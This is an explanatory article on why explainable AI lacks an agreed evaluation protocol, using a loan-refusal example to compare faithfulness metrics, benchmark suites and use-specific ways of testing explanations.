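# Why explainable AI has no agreed evaluation protocol, and what testing explanations on people can show

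## What evaluating an explanation means and why there is no agreed way to do it

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is a field of machine learning research that develops ways to explain a model's outputs in terms people can understand. Many current models, especially deep neural networks, contain millions of numerical values, and nobody can tell why a model gave an output just by reading them. An explanation method is an algorithm that produces an account of why a model gave an output or how it behaves in general. The explainee is the person who receives the account and is meant to understand or use it.

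Stefanowski (2026) complains in *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* that new explanation methods appear steadily, while few studies assess whether they are useful. The field has no agreed evaluation protocol, that is, no fixed procedure that specifies what to measure, on whom or what, in which task, and how to compare the results.

### A refused loan

Suppose a lender's model refuses a loan and four people want an explanation. The applicant may want to understand the decision, find grounds to contest it, and learn what to change to get a better result next time, which are the aims that *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) lists. The loan officer has to decide whether to stand by the refusal or override it. The developer is looking for faults in the model, and an auditor wants to know whether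 it relies on a protected characteristic such as sex, or a stand-in for one. These are four different use cases, because each combines a task, a person receiving the explanation, a purpose and stakes in a different way.

The model in this example is simple so that the arithmetic is easy to follow. It starts from 530 points, adds 2 for every $1,000 of annual income, subtracts 1 for every percentage point of the card limit in use, and adds 5 for every year of credit history. The lender approves anyone who scores at least 600.

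| Feature | Average applicant | This applicant | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual income | $50,000 | $40,000 | −20 |
| Share of card limit in use | 40% | 85% | −45 |
| Credit history | 10 years | 7 years | −15 |
| Score | 640 | 560 | −80 |

The last column is a feature attribution, an explanation that gives each input feature a number for its contribution to the output. These numbers are SHAP values, a method introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017). SHAP divides the difference between the model's output for this case and its average output among the features, so the contributions add up exactly to that difference. For a model that only adds up independent features, each SHAP value is the feature's weight times its distance from the average. For card use, this is −1 × (85 − 40) = −45. When features interact, the effect of one depends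 on which others the calculation has already taken into account, so SHAP averages over every possible order. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, another widely used method, which makes many altered copies of the case, records the model's output for each, and fits a simple model to those outputs, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the original.

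A counterfactual explanation instead states which change to the input would have changed the output. For this applicant, who needed 40 more points, one counterfactual is "Had you been using 45% of your card limit instead of 85%, you would have got the loan", and another is "had you earned $60,000 instead of $40,000". Neither mentions the short credit history, although it lowered the score by 15 points. The attribution includes the credit history but leaves out the pass mark, so the applicant cannot tell from it how many more points they needed. In a model with interactions, the attribution is also a poor guide to the effect of any change. *Explanation Navigator* (2026), a conversational guide for people reading credit-score charts, explains that a SHAP chart accounts for the applicant's current score but does not predict what would happen if the factors changed.

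Different forms of explanation therefore suit different audiences. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) matches counterfactuals to the person affected, LIME to developers and adjudicators, and tests of whether a model relies on a named concept to regulators and fairness auditors. It also lists as drawbacks of counterfactuals that they show people how to game the model and may not reflect how it works internally.

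An applicant may receive an explanation as a letter rather than a column of numbers. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) reproduces a refusal letter for one case in a public dataset of German loan applicants. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrote the letter as part of a process that starts from SHAP values. The letter gives the estimated risk (70%, against a limit of 25%), attributes the refusal mainly to the 48-month term, and suggests requesting a term closer to 18 months. It scored 100% for the accuracy of its values, signs and ranking. That score does not measure whether an 18-month request would have succeeded, and only running the credit model again would show that.

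### Four questions about one explanation

Faithfulness, or fidelity, is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model does. Anyone can check it for the invented model by setting card use to 40% and leaving everything else unchanged. The score does rise by 45. Plausibility is how convincing or sensible the explanation seems to a person, whether or not it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that researchers often conflate the two and that this is dangerous. Their example is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and mistakes a plausible but unfaithful explanation for the model's actual reasoning.

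An evaluation can also test whether an explanation helps the explainee understand the model or act better. One measure of understanding is simulatability, which is how well someone who has seen explanations can predict the model's outputs. For example, the loan officer studies explanations of past decisions and then predicts what the model will do with new applications. If the explanation improves people's actions, the officer might override more of the unjustified refusals, or the applicant might spot a wrong entry in a credit file.

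*A New Perspective on Evaluation Methods for Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Speith and Langer, 2023) arranges such questions as stages. A method supplies information, the information should produce understanding, and the understanding should serve a further goal. Success at one stage does not establish success at the next. People may report that they understand a system and then answer questions about it wrongly. For this reason, *Explainability in Focus* (Stumpf, Teso and Daly, 2025), the report of a research seminar at Dagstuhl in Germany, lists perceived and actual understanding as separate criteria. Success at the last stage also does not prove that the earlier ones went well, because trust in a model can rise merely because the presence of an explanation suggests that a justification exists.

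*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) gives an example of an explanation that divides up the model's score correctly but omits information the applicant could use. US lenders must send a refused applicant the principal reasons for the refusal, and those reasons must accurately describe factors the lender actually scored. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed choosing the reasons with a method related to SHAP, which compares the applicant with an approved reference profile and names the factors with the largest contributions. Suppose a short credit history and high card use together raise the model's estimate of default risk by 4 (in log-odds), but neither raises it alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, each independently. The method splits the joint effect into 2 for each factor, so a notice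 with room for two reasons names late payments and inquiries. But correcting either the credit history or the card use would lower the estimate by the full 4, more than correcting either factor in the notice. If the card-use figure were a clerical error, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would not always work. Shanklin and colleagues point out that if a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, correcting only one changes nothing when both are bad, so neither would get credit in the ranking.

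An explanation can also help users without being faithful to how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that explains a model's answer by highlighting random content words in the text when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users find the highlighted words more convincing, so they rely on the model more when it is right and perform better, even though the highlights have no connection with how the model reached its answers. Better decisions are therefore good evidence that an explanation is useful but weak evidence that it is faithful.

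### The three levels of evaluation

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) introduced the usual way to classify evaluations, by who takes part and what the participants do.

Application-grounded evaluation tests an explanation on its real users as they do their real task. For example, a lender could have loan officers decide actual applications with and without explanations, then compare the decisions. Doshi-Velez and Kim also recommend a comparison with explanations that human colleagues write. This level of evaluation requires the fewest assumptions because it directly measures whether the explanation serves its purpose. It is also slow and expensive because it needs trained staff's time and careful experimental design. If the explanations don't help, the outcome alone may not show whether they were wrong, unclear or ignored.

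In human-grounded evaluation, participants, often without special training, do a proxy task, which is a simplified substitute for the task the explanation should help with. They might choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output for a new case, or say what would have to change for the output to change. Researchers can recruit more people for less money this way, but they assume that the simple task preserves what matters in the real one. Stefanowski describes an online survey in which 148 respondents picked the best of several explanations of how a network had recognised animals in photographs. A method called ProtoPNet came first with 1,045 ranking points, ahead of two others with 763 and 643. However, respondents who had never used explanation methods preferred the runner-up, so the ranking depended partly on who answered. The survey measured preference, which is closer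 to plausibility than to understanding.

Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people. It uses a formula as a proxy for quality, such as how few features the explanation uses or how far the score moves when a program resets the features the explanation ranks highest. Such tests cost little, and a researcher can repeat them on thousands of cases. They rest on the assumption that the formula tracks something an explainee needs, so Doshi-Velez and Kim consider them most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the kind of model or formula used. They also accept such tests when a method is immature or when experiments on people would be unethical.

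Researchers mostly use the cheapest kind of evaluation, which doesn't involve people. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found tests with people in only 128 of 18,254 papers.

### Why explanations have no answer key

Predictive accuracy is much easier to agree on. The lender sets aside past loans whose outcomes it knows, runs the model on them, and counts how often the prediction matches the outcome. Two teams with the same model and the same held-out loans will get the same figure. *What Does Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Actually Tell Us?* (Sokol and Vogt, 2024) contrasts these well-defined measures with the lack of agreed criteria and protocols for explanations.

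A classifier with high accuracy can still need an explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it was right on 94% of held-out examples. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject.

No archive of past loans contains the correct explanation for each decision. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) observe in *Unifying VXAI* that writing one down would require knowing the model's internal reasoning, which is what an explanation should supply. Human labels cannot substitute for this knowledge. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people who understood the model well enough to label its reasons would not need the explanation, and people who do not understand it can only record what they think it should have used. Agreement with their labels therefore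 measures plausibility. If the loan officer sees an attribution with the applicant's postcode at the top, the model may really rely on postcodes or the explanation method may be wrong, and the attribution alone cannot show which.

Researchers can avoid this problem by building a model whose workings they already know, like the three-feature one above, and comparing explanations with those workings. This gives them a reference answer for that model, but not for the opaque models that people most want explained.

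Two established measures of faithfulness, sufficiency and comprehensiveness, can disagree about an explanation even when evaluators know exactly how the model works. For example, a model might refuse anyone with a bankruptcy or a recent default, and the explanation given to an applicant with both might mention only the bankruptcy. The sufficiency test deletes the default and keeps the bankruptcy. The model still refuses, so the explanation passes because the bankruptcy is enough to produce the result. The comprehensiveness test deletes the bankruptcy and keeps the default. The model again refuses, so the explanation fails because the result did not depend on the bankruptcy.

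Shanklin and colleagues prove that these two measures, and a third that compares attributions with actual changes in the score, can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. In their view, none of the three is faulty. A list of features can be read as different claims about the model, and each measure tests a different one. Which claim matters depends on how the explanation will be used. Their argument covers attributions and lists of selected features, and it allows for firm standards once the use is fixed.

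### How many measures there are

Dembinsky and colleagues searched the literature only for automatic measures. They found 362 relevant publications and sorted their contributions into 41 families of similar metrics. Stumpf and colleagues report that the philosopher Timo Speith presented preliminary results from a wider review at the Dagstuhl seminar in spring 2025. He had found nearly 250 proposed properties for evaluating explainable AI across 160 publications. The two counts are not comparable, because a property is a quality such as faithfulness or clarity, while a metric is one way of measuring it.

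The disagreement comes from how the measures relate to one another, not from how many there are. *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics* (Gipiškis and Kurasova, 2026) examined eleven surveys from 2021 to 2025 and found the same metric name used for different calculations, different names used for the same property, and new metrics introduced without stating which property they were meant to measure. A good counterfactual should require a small change, alter few features, stay within what the applicant can do, and describe a realistic person. Stefanowski notes that many such criteria conflict, and that designers of new methods tend to report the ones their method does well on. *Self-Explainability in Self-Adaptive and Self-Organising Systems*, a review from June 2026, still found no unified standard and concluded that researchers choose metrics by their own sense of what suits the case.

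Researchers draw four conclusions from this situation. Some want a common set of automatic tests for every explanation method, because results can't be compared without one. Others think the applicant's letter and the auditor's report need separate tests, each designed for its own use. A third group gives priority to trials with explainees, arguing that an explanation has worked only if it helps somebody understand more or decide better. A fourth group, including Sokol and Vogt, treats explaining as a conversation and would evaluate interactive explanations, which develop over several turns as the explainee asks questions, objects or gives feedback.

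## The case for common automatic tests

Researchers who want a common set of automatic tests would like to compare explanation methods as they compare predictive models, on the same data and with the same formula, so that any laboratory can repeat the result. Trials with people make this difficult, and not only because they are expensive. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a technical review, objects that a new group of participants can give different answers and that some questions need expertise the participants lack. Its example is a picture of a bullmastiff. Participants who know little about dogs may give a high score to an explanation that highlights features all dogs share, even though the network had to tell this breed from others. Dembinsky and colleagues add that ratings of the same explanation vary with the task and with the raters' cultural background.

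### Why approval cannot establish faithfulness

The main objection applies even to better-run trials, because people's approval of an explanation depends partly on what they already believe and not only on whether it is faithful to the model. Herman (2017), in *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability*, separates descriptive explanations, which match the model as closely as their form allows, from persuasive ones, which match it less closely in order to suit the user. People understand and trust a model more readily when it fits their expectations. If those expectations are wrong, an explanation method can get better ratings by moving towards the error. Suppose most refused applicants assume their income was too low. A letter that gives income as the reason will seem right to them even if they lost more points for card use. Herman also expects the bias to build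 up over time, because the methods with the best results get published and other researchers then imitate them.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that tests of faithfulness should not use human ratings of explanations or human labels of the "correct" reasons, partly because an explanation has to be accurate even when the model is wrong. If a network tells wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, a faithful explanation highlights the snow, and a person who marks it down for ignoring the animal is penalising an accurate explanation.

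Neither paper excludes people from evaluation altogether. Herman proposes two steps. A researcher first fits the most faithful explanation available, such as a decision tree 40 levels deep, and checks it with a formula. The researcher then adapts the explanation to its readers, for example by cutting the tree to 10 levels, and asks people to judge the result. Jacovi and Goldberg describe one human task that does bear on faithfulness, a simulatability test in which people see only the input and the explanation. The test measures how well they predict the model's output, not what they think of the explanation.

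The argument is sound, but it only rules out approval as evidence of faithfulness. Whether any particular formula is better evidence depends on how the formula works.

### Deletion tests

A deletion test removes features in the order of importance that the explanation gives and tracks the model's output. If the order is right, the output should fall quickly. Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *M4*, score an explanation by the average fall:

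MoRF = [1 / (L + 1)] × Σ [f(x) − f(x⁽ᵏ⁾)], summed over k = 0, 1, …, L

Here f(x) is the output for the original input, x⁽ᵏ⁾ is the input without its k highest-ranked features, and L is the number of removal steps. MoRF stands for "most relevant first", and a higher score is better. An insertion test instead adds features to a blank input, starting with the most important, and measures how fast the output recovers.

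Most models need a value for every feature, so researchers "remove" a feature by replacing its value with another, called a baseline. For example, the model f = 3a + 2b + c outputs 6 when all three features equal 1. One explanation ranks the features a, b, c and another ranks them b, c, a. In the data, a, b and c average 0.9, 0.2 and 0.

| Baseline | Order of removal | Output after each step | MoRF |
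|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | a, b, c | 6 → 3 → 1 → 0 | 3.5 |
| Zero | b, c, a | 6 → 4 → 3 → 0 | 2.75 |
| Feature average | a, b, c | 6 → 5.7 → 4.1 → 3.1 | 1.275 |
| Feature average | b, c, a | 6 → 4.4 → 3.4 → 3.1 | 1.775 |

The order a, b, c wins when features are set to zero, and b, c, a wins when they are set to their averages. Both results are correct. Setting a to zero lowers the output by 3 points, but setting it to its average lowers it by only 0.3, because a is close to its average in this case. The test with zeros measures how much each feature adds in total, and the test with averages measures how much it makes this case's output differ from a typical one. SHAP values also measure the difference from a typical case (0.3, 1.6 and 1 for a, b and c in this model, if the features are independent), so a SHAP ranking wins on this model when the baseline is the average and loses when it is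 zero.

Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, prove that for linear models in general, which explanation methods score best depends on how the tester alters the features. When the baseline is zero, removing a feature changes the output by the feature's weight times its value, so Gradient-Input, which multiplies the two, is among the best-scoring methods. When the tester instead adds random noise to the feature, the change depends on the weight alone, so the best methods report how sensitive the output is to each feature.

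The same group then tested more than 15 attribution methods on ResNet50, an image classifier, with over 2,000 photographs. The baselines included random noise, a single colour, and shuffled or averaged patches. The ranking of methods under deletion changed substantially with the baseline. Insertion gave steadier rankings, but this was because about 80% of its score came from images unlike anything in the training data, so the score mostly reflected how the network handles such images.

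Deletion can have the same problem. In their worked example of how to document a metric, Gipiškis and Kurasova warn that an explanation method could score well by picking pixels whose removal leaves an unnatural image. The unnatural image would lower the network's confidence, whether or not those pixels had mattered to its original prediction.

A method can also score well because it works the same way as the test. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) notes that Value Zeroing, which sets features to zero and measures the effect, should in theory get the best possible score on a deletion test that tracks changes in probability. The study instead counted how often the model's answer flipped, which may weaken the advantage. Li and colleagues suspect that a similar overlap explains LIME's high scores on text models. If the evaluator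 wants to know the effect of zeroing features, a method that measures it directly deserves the top score. For any other purpose, the score is weak evidence of how the method compares with others.

A related measure called infidelity makes random changes to the input and checks whether the attributions predict what happens to the output:

Infidelity = average over random changes I of [φ · I − (f(x) − f(x − I))]²

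The symbol φ stands for the list of attributions, I for the amounts subtracted from each feature, and φ · I for the sum of each attribution times its amount. A lower score is better. For the three-feature model, the weights 3, 2 and 1 predict every change exactly, so they score zero. The SHAP values score worse because lowering a by 1 lowers the output by 3, while a's SHAP value of 0.3 predicts a drop of only 0.3. The formula treats attributions as rates of change, but a SHAP value is a share of a difference in output.

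### Stability and randomisation tests

Stability tests check whether a small change in the input produces only a small change in the explanation. A common version looks for the worst case near the original input x:

Instability = maximum over nearby x′ of ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖

The bars show the size of a difference, so the fraction compares the change in the explanation with the change in the input. Two applicants whose incomes differ by $10 should not get completely different reasons for a refusal.

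A low score alone is not evidence that an explanation is faithful. A fixed list of numbers unrelated to the model would get a zero. Two explanations that both describe the three-feature model exactly can also get different scores. One that reports the weights gets a zero because it is the same for every input, while one that reports weight times value gets a 3, because raising a by 0.1 raises its attribution by 0.3.

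Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that stability tests are more useful for disproving faithfulness than for proving it. One pair of similar inputs with similar outputs but very different explanations counts against a method, whereas proof would require checking an enormous number of inputs. The reasoning also assumes that a model treats similar inputs similarly. If a lender's model adds a penalty once card use passes 90% of the credit limit, applicants at 89% and 91% should get different explanations. *OpenXAI* (Agarwal, Ley and colleagues, 2022) therefore includes versions of the stability test that compare the change in the explanation with the change in the model's output or internal representation.

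Randomisation tests catch the explanation that ignores the model. The tester replaces the trained network's weights θ with random values θ′, produces a new explanation for the same input, and measures how similar the two are:

Randomisation score = similarity of φ(x; θ) and φ(x; θ′)

A high similarity means the explanation hardly depends on anything the network learned. Some methods for explaining image classifiers produce pictures that mostly trace the edges of objects, and these can look convincing whatever the network has learned. The fixed list that got a perfect stability score fails this test. Passing the test shows less than failing it, since an explanation can change along with the weights and still describe them badly. *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* (Hedström, Bommer and colleagues, 2023) also notes that several research groups have found confounding factors that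 affect the outcome of the best-known version of the test.

### Tests with a known answer

When researchers have built the data or the model themselves, one simple score is the overlap between the k features the explanation ranks highest and the k that really matter most:

Agreement = (number of features in both top-k lists) / k

Knowing how a dataset was generated is not enough to judge explanations of a model trained on it. Agarwal and colleagues describe a dataset whose labels depend only on features A and B, while C and D are correlated with them. A model trained on this data might use C and D and still be very accurate. An explanation that correctly reported C and D would then fail the test, because the test compares it with the features that determine the labels, not the features the model uses.

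Agarwal and colleagues designed their own generator, SynthGauss, to prevent this. It creates well-separated clusters of points with independent features. For each cluster, it randomly picks which features matter and how much, then computes the labels from those features. They prove that any accurate model trained on this data must rely on the intended features. The guarantee depends on independence, which real credit data lacks, since income, debt and card use tend to be correlated.

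Li and colleagues create their answer key by painting small patches onto photographs and reversing the labels of the altered images. A network can learn the reversed labels only by using the patches, so a faithful explanation should highlight them. *XAI-Units* (2025) avoids training by pairing synthetic data with neural networks whose weights the researchers set by hand. Each pair isolates one behaviour, as a unit test in programming checks one function, and the researchers do not claim to rank methods definitively. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) extends the approach to time series, where reliable answer keys had been largely unavailable, and also covers binary images and tabular data.

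Known-answer tests have revealed errors that other scores did not. Stefanowski describes experiments by Riccardo Guidotti on methods that explain a model by fitting a simpler one to it. The explanation could be wrong even when the two models' predictions agreed closely. As the number of features grew, rule-based methods missed some of the features in the true rule, and attribution methods missed relevant features or gave them the wrong weight.

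Even for a fully transparent model, the answer key can be defined in more than one way. For f = 3a + 2b + c, a key based on the weights ranks a first, while a key based on differences from the average ranks b first. A correct SHAP ranking would get an agreement score of 0 for the top feature under the first key and 1 under the second.

### What benchmark suites fix and what they leave open

A benchmark suite packages these tests with data and models so that different teams run them the same way. The three best-known suites for feature attribution standardise different things.

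OpenXAI standardizes the most. It supplies synthetic data and seven real datasets, three of which are about credit and have between 1,000 and about 102,000 records. It also includes trained models, six attribution methods, a random explainer for comparison, and public leaderboards. It has eleven metrics, by the count in the paper's abstract, covering faithfulness, stability and fairness. The fairness metrics check whether explanations are about as faithful and stable for a minority group as for the majority. A lender can add its own data or method. The first release covered only tabular data, and the user still has to decide which leaderboard matters.

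*No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* (2026) counts more than 30 metrics in the Quantus toolkit and calls it among the most comprehensive frameworks. Users supply their own model, data and explanations, then choose the metrics and settings. For example, *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) picked two of the faithfulness metrics in Quantus as suited to tabular classification. Another team could pick two others and also accurately report that it had measured faithfulness with Quantus.

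M4 covers images and text. Li and colleagues used a fixed dataset of film reviews and a fixed set of 5,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large public collection. They applied the same formulas to nine image models and five text models. M4 measures only faithfulness, and its only text task is deciding whether a review is positive or negative.

### When metrics disagree

M4 made it possible to check whether faithfulness metrics agree when everything else is the same. The benchmark uses five: MoRF and infidelity, which are described above, and SynScore, ABPC and PScore. SynScore measures how well explanations find the painted patches. ABPC runs the deletion test twice, once from the most important feature down and once from the least important up, and takes the difference between the two curves. PScore compares an explanation with the average of those the same method gives for several models.

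The results for one network, ResNet-50, show that how well an explanation method appears to perform depends on the metric. All three methods in the table use gradients, which measure how fast the network's output changes as part of its input or internal representation changes. GradCAM uses the gradients at a late layer of the network, Integrated Gradients adds them up along a path from a baseline to the image, and SmoothGrad averages them over noisy copies of the image.

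| Metric | Better score | Random values | GradCAM | Integrated Gradients | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoRF | higher | 0.599 | 0.628 | 0.709 | 0.701 |
| ABPC | higher | 0.008 | 0.424 | 0.377 | 0.369 |
| PScore | higher | – | 0.835 | 0.812 | 0.820 |
| Infidelity | lower | 3.015 | 2.496 | 2.373 | 2.323 |
| SynScore | higher | 0.078 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.998 |

Each method comes first on at least one metric. GradCAM is best on three and worst on the other two. Under MoRF, GradCAM barely beats a random explanation, because masking enough of a picture in any order ruins the prediction. ABPC cancels out that general damage, so the random explanation's score drops almost to zero.

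Across all combinations of model and method, the correlations between pairs of metrics ranged from −0.59 for infidelity and PScore to 0.58 for ABPC and PScore. These two pairs agreed about equally well, because lower infidelity is better. MoRF had almost no correlation with PScore (−0.01) or infidelity (−0.06), and only 0.29 with ABPC, although MoRF and ABPC rely on the same kind of deletion. The infidelity figures should be read with some caution, because infidelity scores varied far more on VGG16, an older network, than on any other, and outliers can distort this kind of correlation.

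Agreement with PScore is also weak evidence that another metric is valid. An explanation method that ignored the model and traced the edges in each photograph would get a perfect PScore, because it would give the same picture for every network, but it would fail a randomisation test.

Li and colleagues put the five metrics on a common scale and averaged them, but still found no method that was reliably best. Integrated Gradients did well on two larger versions of ResNet but not on ResNet-50. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes earlier work in which Richard Tomsett and colleagues found the same weak correlations. They also found that metrics depended heavily on settings their inventors had not documented. The 2026 paper recommends using several different metrics and reporting where they disagree.

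### Testing the metrics themselves

Disagreement between metrics does not by itself show which one is wrong. Hedström and colleagues built a framework called MetaQuantus to test metrics directly. Without an answer key, they cannot establish whether a metric measures faithfulness, so they check in two ways whether it behaves reliably.

A good metric should withstand noise and react to disruption. To test the first, the researchers change the image or the network's weights so slightly that the prediction stays the same, then check that the scores and the ranking of methods also stay the same. To test the second, they change the image or the weights enough to alter the prediction, then check that the scores change and get worse. They average the four results, two from each test, to get a number between 0 and 1, where 1 is ideal.

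None of the ten metrics tested on ImageNet scored close to 1. The best, a deletion test called Pixel-Flipping, scored 0.698. Faithfulness Correlation, which removes random groups of features and correlates the change in output with the sum of their attributions, scored lowest, at 0.480.

One component of that low score measures how often a method keeps its rank after changes too small to affect the prediction. Under Faithfulness Correlation, this happened only about 34% of the time. Ranking the experiment's three methods at random would have matched about 33% of the time, so choosing a method by its Faithfulness Correlation in this setting was about as good as choosing at random. Under Pixel-Flipping, methods kept their rank about 71% of the time.

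Even a highly reliable metric could measure the wrong thing. For example, the edge-tracing method that gets a perfect PScore would get the same score every time. MetaQuantus can eliminate bad metrics, and researchers also use it to check proposed improvements. *Evaluate with the Inverse* (2025) used it to test a refinement that compares the quality of an explanation with that of its inverse, an idea similar to the one behind ABPC.

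### Better metrics and fixed settings

Defenders of common tests see disagreement as a reason to improve the tests, and some of this evidence supports that view. ABPC corrects a fault in MoRF, and the MetaQuantus results are a reason to stop relying on Faithfulness Correlation in settings like the one tested.

Picard and colleagues try to improve the baseline. A good baseline should remove information without producing an image that is strange to the network, and none of the 11 they tested met both conditions. Patches that look empty to people, such as plain grey or black, still led the network to predict some class with confidence. Filling the gap with a realistic image generator does not help either. If a network recognises a husky by the snow, the generator replaces the snow with more snow, so the deletion test removes no information. They instead compute, for each network, an image that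 brings the activity feeding its final layer as close to zero as possible. This image removed information better than the standard baselines and stayed closer to the training data. But each network then needs its own baseline, which makes scores harder to compare across networks.

*DeepFaith* (2025) unifies ten existing metrics in one mathematical objective and uses it to train a method for producing explanations. It offers this objective as a substitute for known correct explanations, which are not available. High scores on those ten metrics would be weak evidence that the method is faithful, because it was trained to achieve them.

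Jacovi and Goldberg defend measurement differently, by lowering what a test has to prove. An explanation is simpler than the model, so it must be wrong for some inputs, and anyone who looks for a counterexample will find one. They want researchers to measure how faithful a method is for a given model, task or type of input, and to decide when it is faithful enough for practical use. A common test that gives scores suits this purpose better than one that gives only a pass or fail.

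Shanklin and colleagues distinguish three possible reasons why faithfulness metrics disagree: researchers may hold rival ideas of what faithfulness is, they may turn the same idea into different precise questions, or they may measure the same quantity with different errors. More accurate metrics would remove only the errors. The team rewrote eight metrics in a common form and found that each compares the model's output for the original input with its output for altered inputs. The metrics differ in which alterations they use, what response counts in the explanation's favour, and how they combine the results. The team therefore attributes the disagreement mainly to the second cause, different questions.

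The MetaQuantus results show that error also contributes to disagreement between tests, but it cannot explain the disagreement over the model f = 3a + 2b + c. Every number in that example is exact, yet the two deletion tests give their best scores to different feature orders. If the field agreed to use feature averages as the baseline, published results would become comparable, and the order b, c, a would score best. A developer who wanted to know what happens when a sensor fails and sends a zero would still need the zero-baseline test, which ranks feature a first.

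## The case for a separate test for each use

The right deletion test depends on what the evaluator wants to know. Researchers who want a separate test for each use think this is true of testing explanations in general. They say an explanation can be good only for a particular person with a particular purpose, so an evaluator who has specified neither has nothing definite to measure.

### Good for whom, and for what

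*Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (Sokol and Flach, 2021) defines explainability as insights that lead to understanding. People reach that understanding by reasoning about information from the model, so it depends on what they already know. A diagram of a small decision tree can explain a prediction to someone who knows how to follow the branches and what the features mean. A diagram of a very deep tree explains little because few people can work through it, so an algorithm has to do part of the reasoning, for example by finding a similar case that got a different prediction. An accurate diagram can also mislead people who lack background knowledge. In a study that Sokol and Flach cite, people without technical training took the feature at the top of a tree to be the most important one.

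An inaccurate picture can serve its readers well. Sokol and Flach give the example of an underground map, which distorts scale and distance but shows passengers how to get around. *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Páez, 2020) uses the same example and adds that the map must get the number of lines, the stations and the intersections right. A test for passengers would check these features. The map would fail a test of distances, which would matter to someone deciding whether to walk between two stations but not to someone changing trains.

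Quality can depend on purpose without being a matter of taste. Once the purpose is fixed, a map with a missing interchange is a bad map even if passengers like it. Páez borrows a phrase from the philosopher Catherine Elgin, who calls a model "true enough" when it departs from the truth only in ways that don't matter for its purpose. He also asks that a simplified model of an AI system be as faithful as possible and come with a full statement of its limitations, much as a map might be marked "not to scale".

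In *A Means-End Account of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Buchholz (2022) writes that an evaluator has to specify what to explain, to whom, why, and how. The first three describe the end, and the explanation method is the means. A method is suitable if and only if it furthers the end, so an evaluator cannot judge it without a detailed enough description of the end. A refused applicant with no technical training may want to know why the details on the form led to a refusal, which rules out a detailed account of the model's internal processes. An applicant interested in machine learning may ask the same question and also ask how the model works inside. That applicant has two different ends, so knowing the audience is not enough to choose a test.

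Explanations that look alike can also need different tests. Buchholz compares two systems that explain their outputs in sentences. One labels photographs of birds and might report that a bird is a Western Grebe because of its long white neck, yellow beak and red eye. The other controls a car and might report that it is driving forward because its lane is clear. The bird system describes visible features that fit its answer, whereas the car system's sentence is based on the network's attention. An evaluator could check the bird explanation against the photograph and a bird guide, but would have to examine the network to check the car explanation, because a clear lane in the video would not show that the network had used it.

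Research papers often don't say what their explanations are meant to achieve. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, used a language model to classify 617 papers on explainability from three leading machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. They found that 77% proposed a new method, but only 11% formally defined what an explanation should achieve. In a sample of 25 of the model's answers, 88% matched the researchers' own. They also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods, and 44% said that not knowing how to check an explanation's quality was a difficulty.

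### Which qualities matter for which use

Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts*, studied how priorities differ between uses. They asked 35 experts in explainable AI, nearly all of them researchers, to rate the importance of 12 qualities of explanations for each of six uses. Two experts without experience in model development skipped the first use. The table gives the average ratings for half of the qualities, on a scale from 1 to 5.

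| Quality | Improving the model | Assessing what it can do | Making a decision with it | Adjusting how it behaves | Learning about the domain | Auditing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 4.61 | 4.09 | 4.14 | 4.26 | 4.20 | 4.54 |
| Stability | 4.27 | 4.00 | 3.83 | 4.00 | 4.17 | 3.83 |
| Coverage | 3.67 | 3.23 | 3.11 | 3.80 | 4.00 | 4.37 |
| Comprehensibility | 3.94 | 4.20 | 3.97 | 3.63 | 4.14 | 3.49 |
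| Interactivity | 3.33 | 3.80 | 4.29 | 4.31 | 3.86 | 3.89 |
| Actionability | 3.48 | 3.69 | 3.91 | 3.86 | 3.29 | 3.06 |

Coverage means that the explanation includes everything the model uses, or that it helps people understand many outputs. (The survey's word is "completeness", which has a different meaning in the theorems below.) Coverage varied the most of these six, ranking third of the 12 qualities for auditing and last for making a decision. One expert commented that coverage matters for understanding a whole system, which a decision-maker mostly does not need. Faithfulness varied much less and never fell below 4.

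Two qualities not in the table also got high ratings for every use: stating the explanation's limits and showing how certain the model is. Liao and colleagues note that few methods at the time supported either one, and they knew of no established way to measure the second. A benchmark built only from existing metrics would have left out both.

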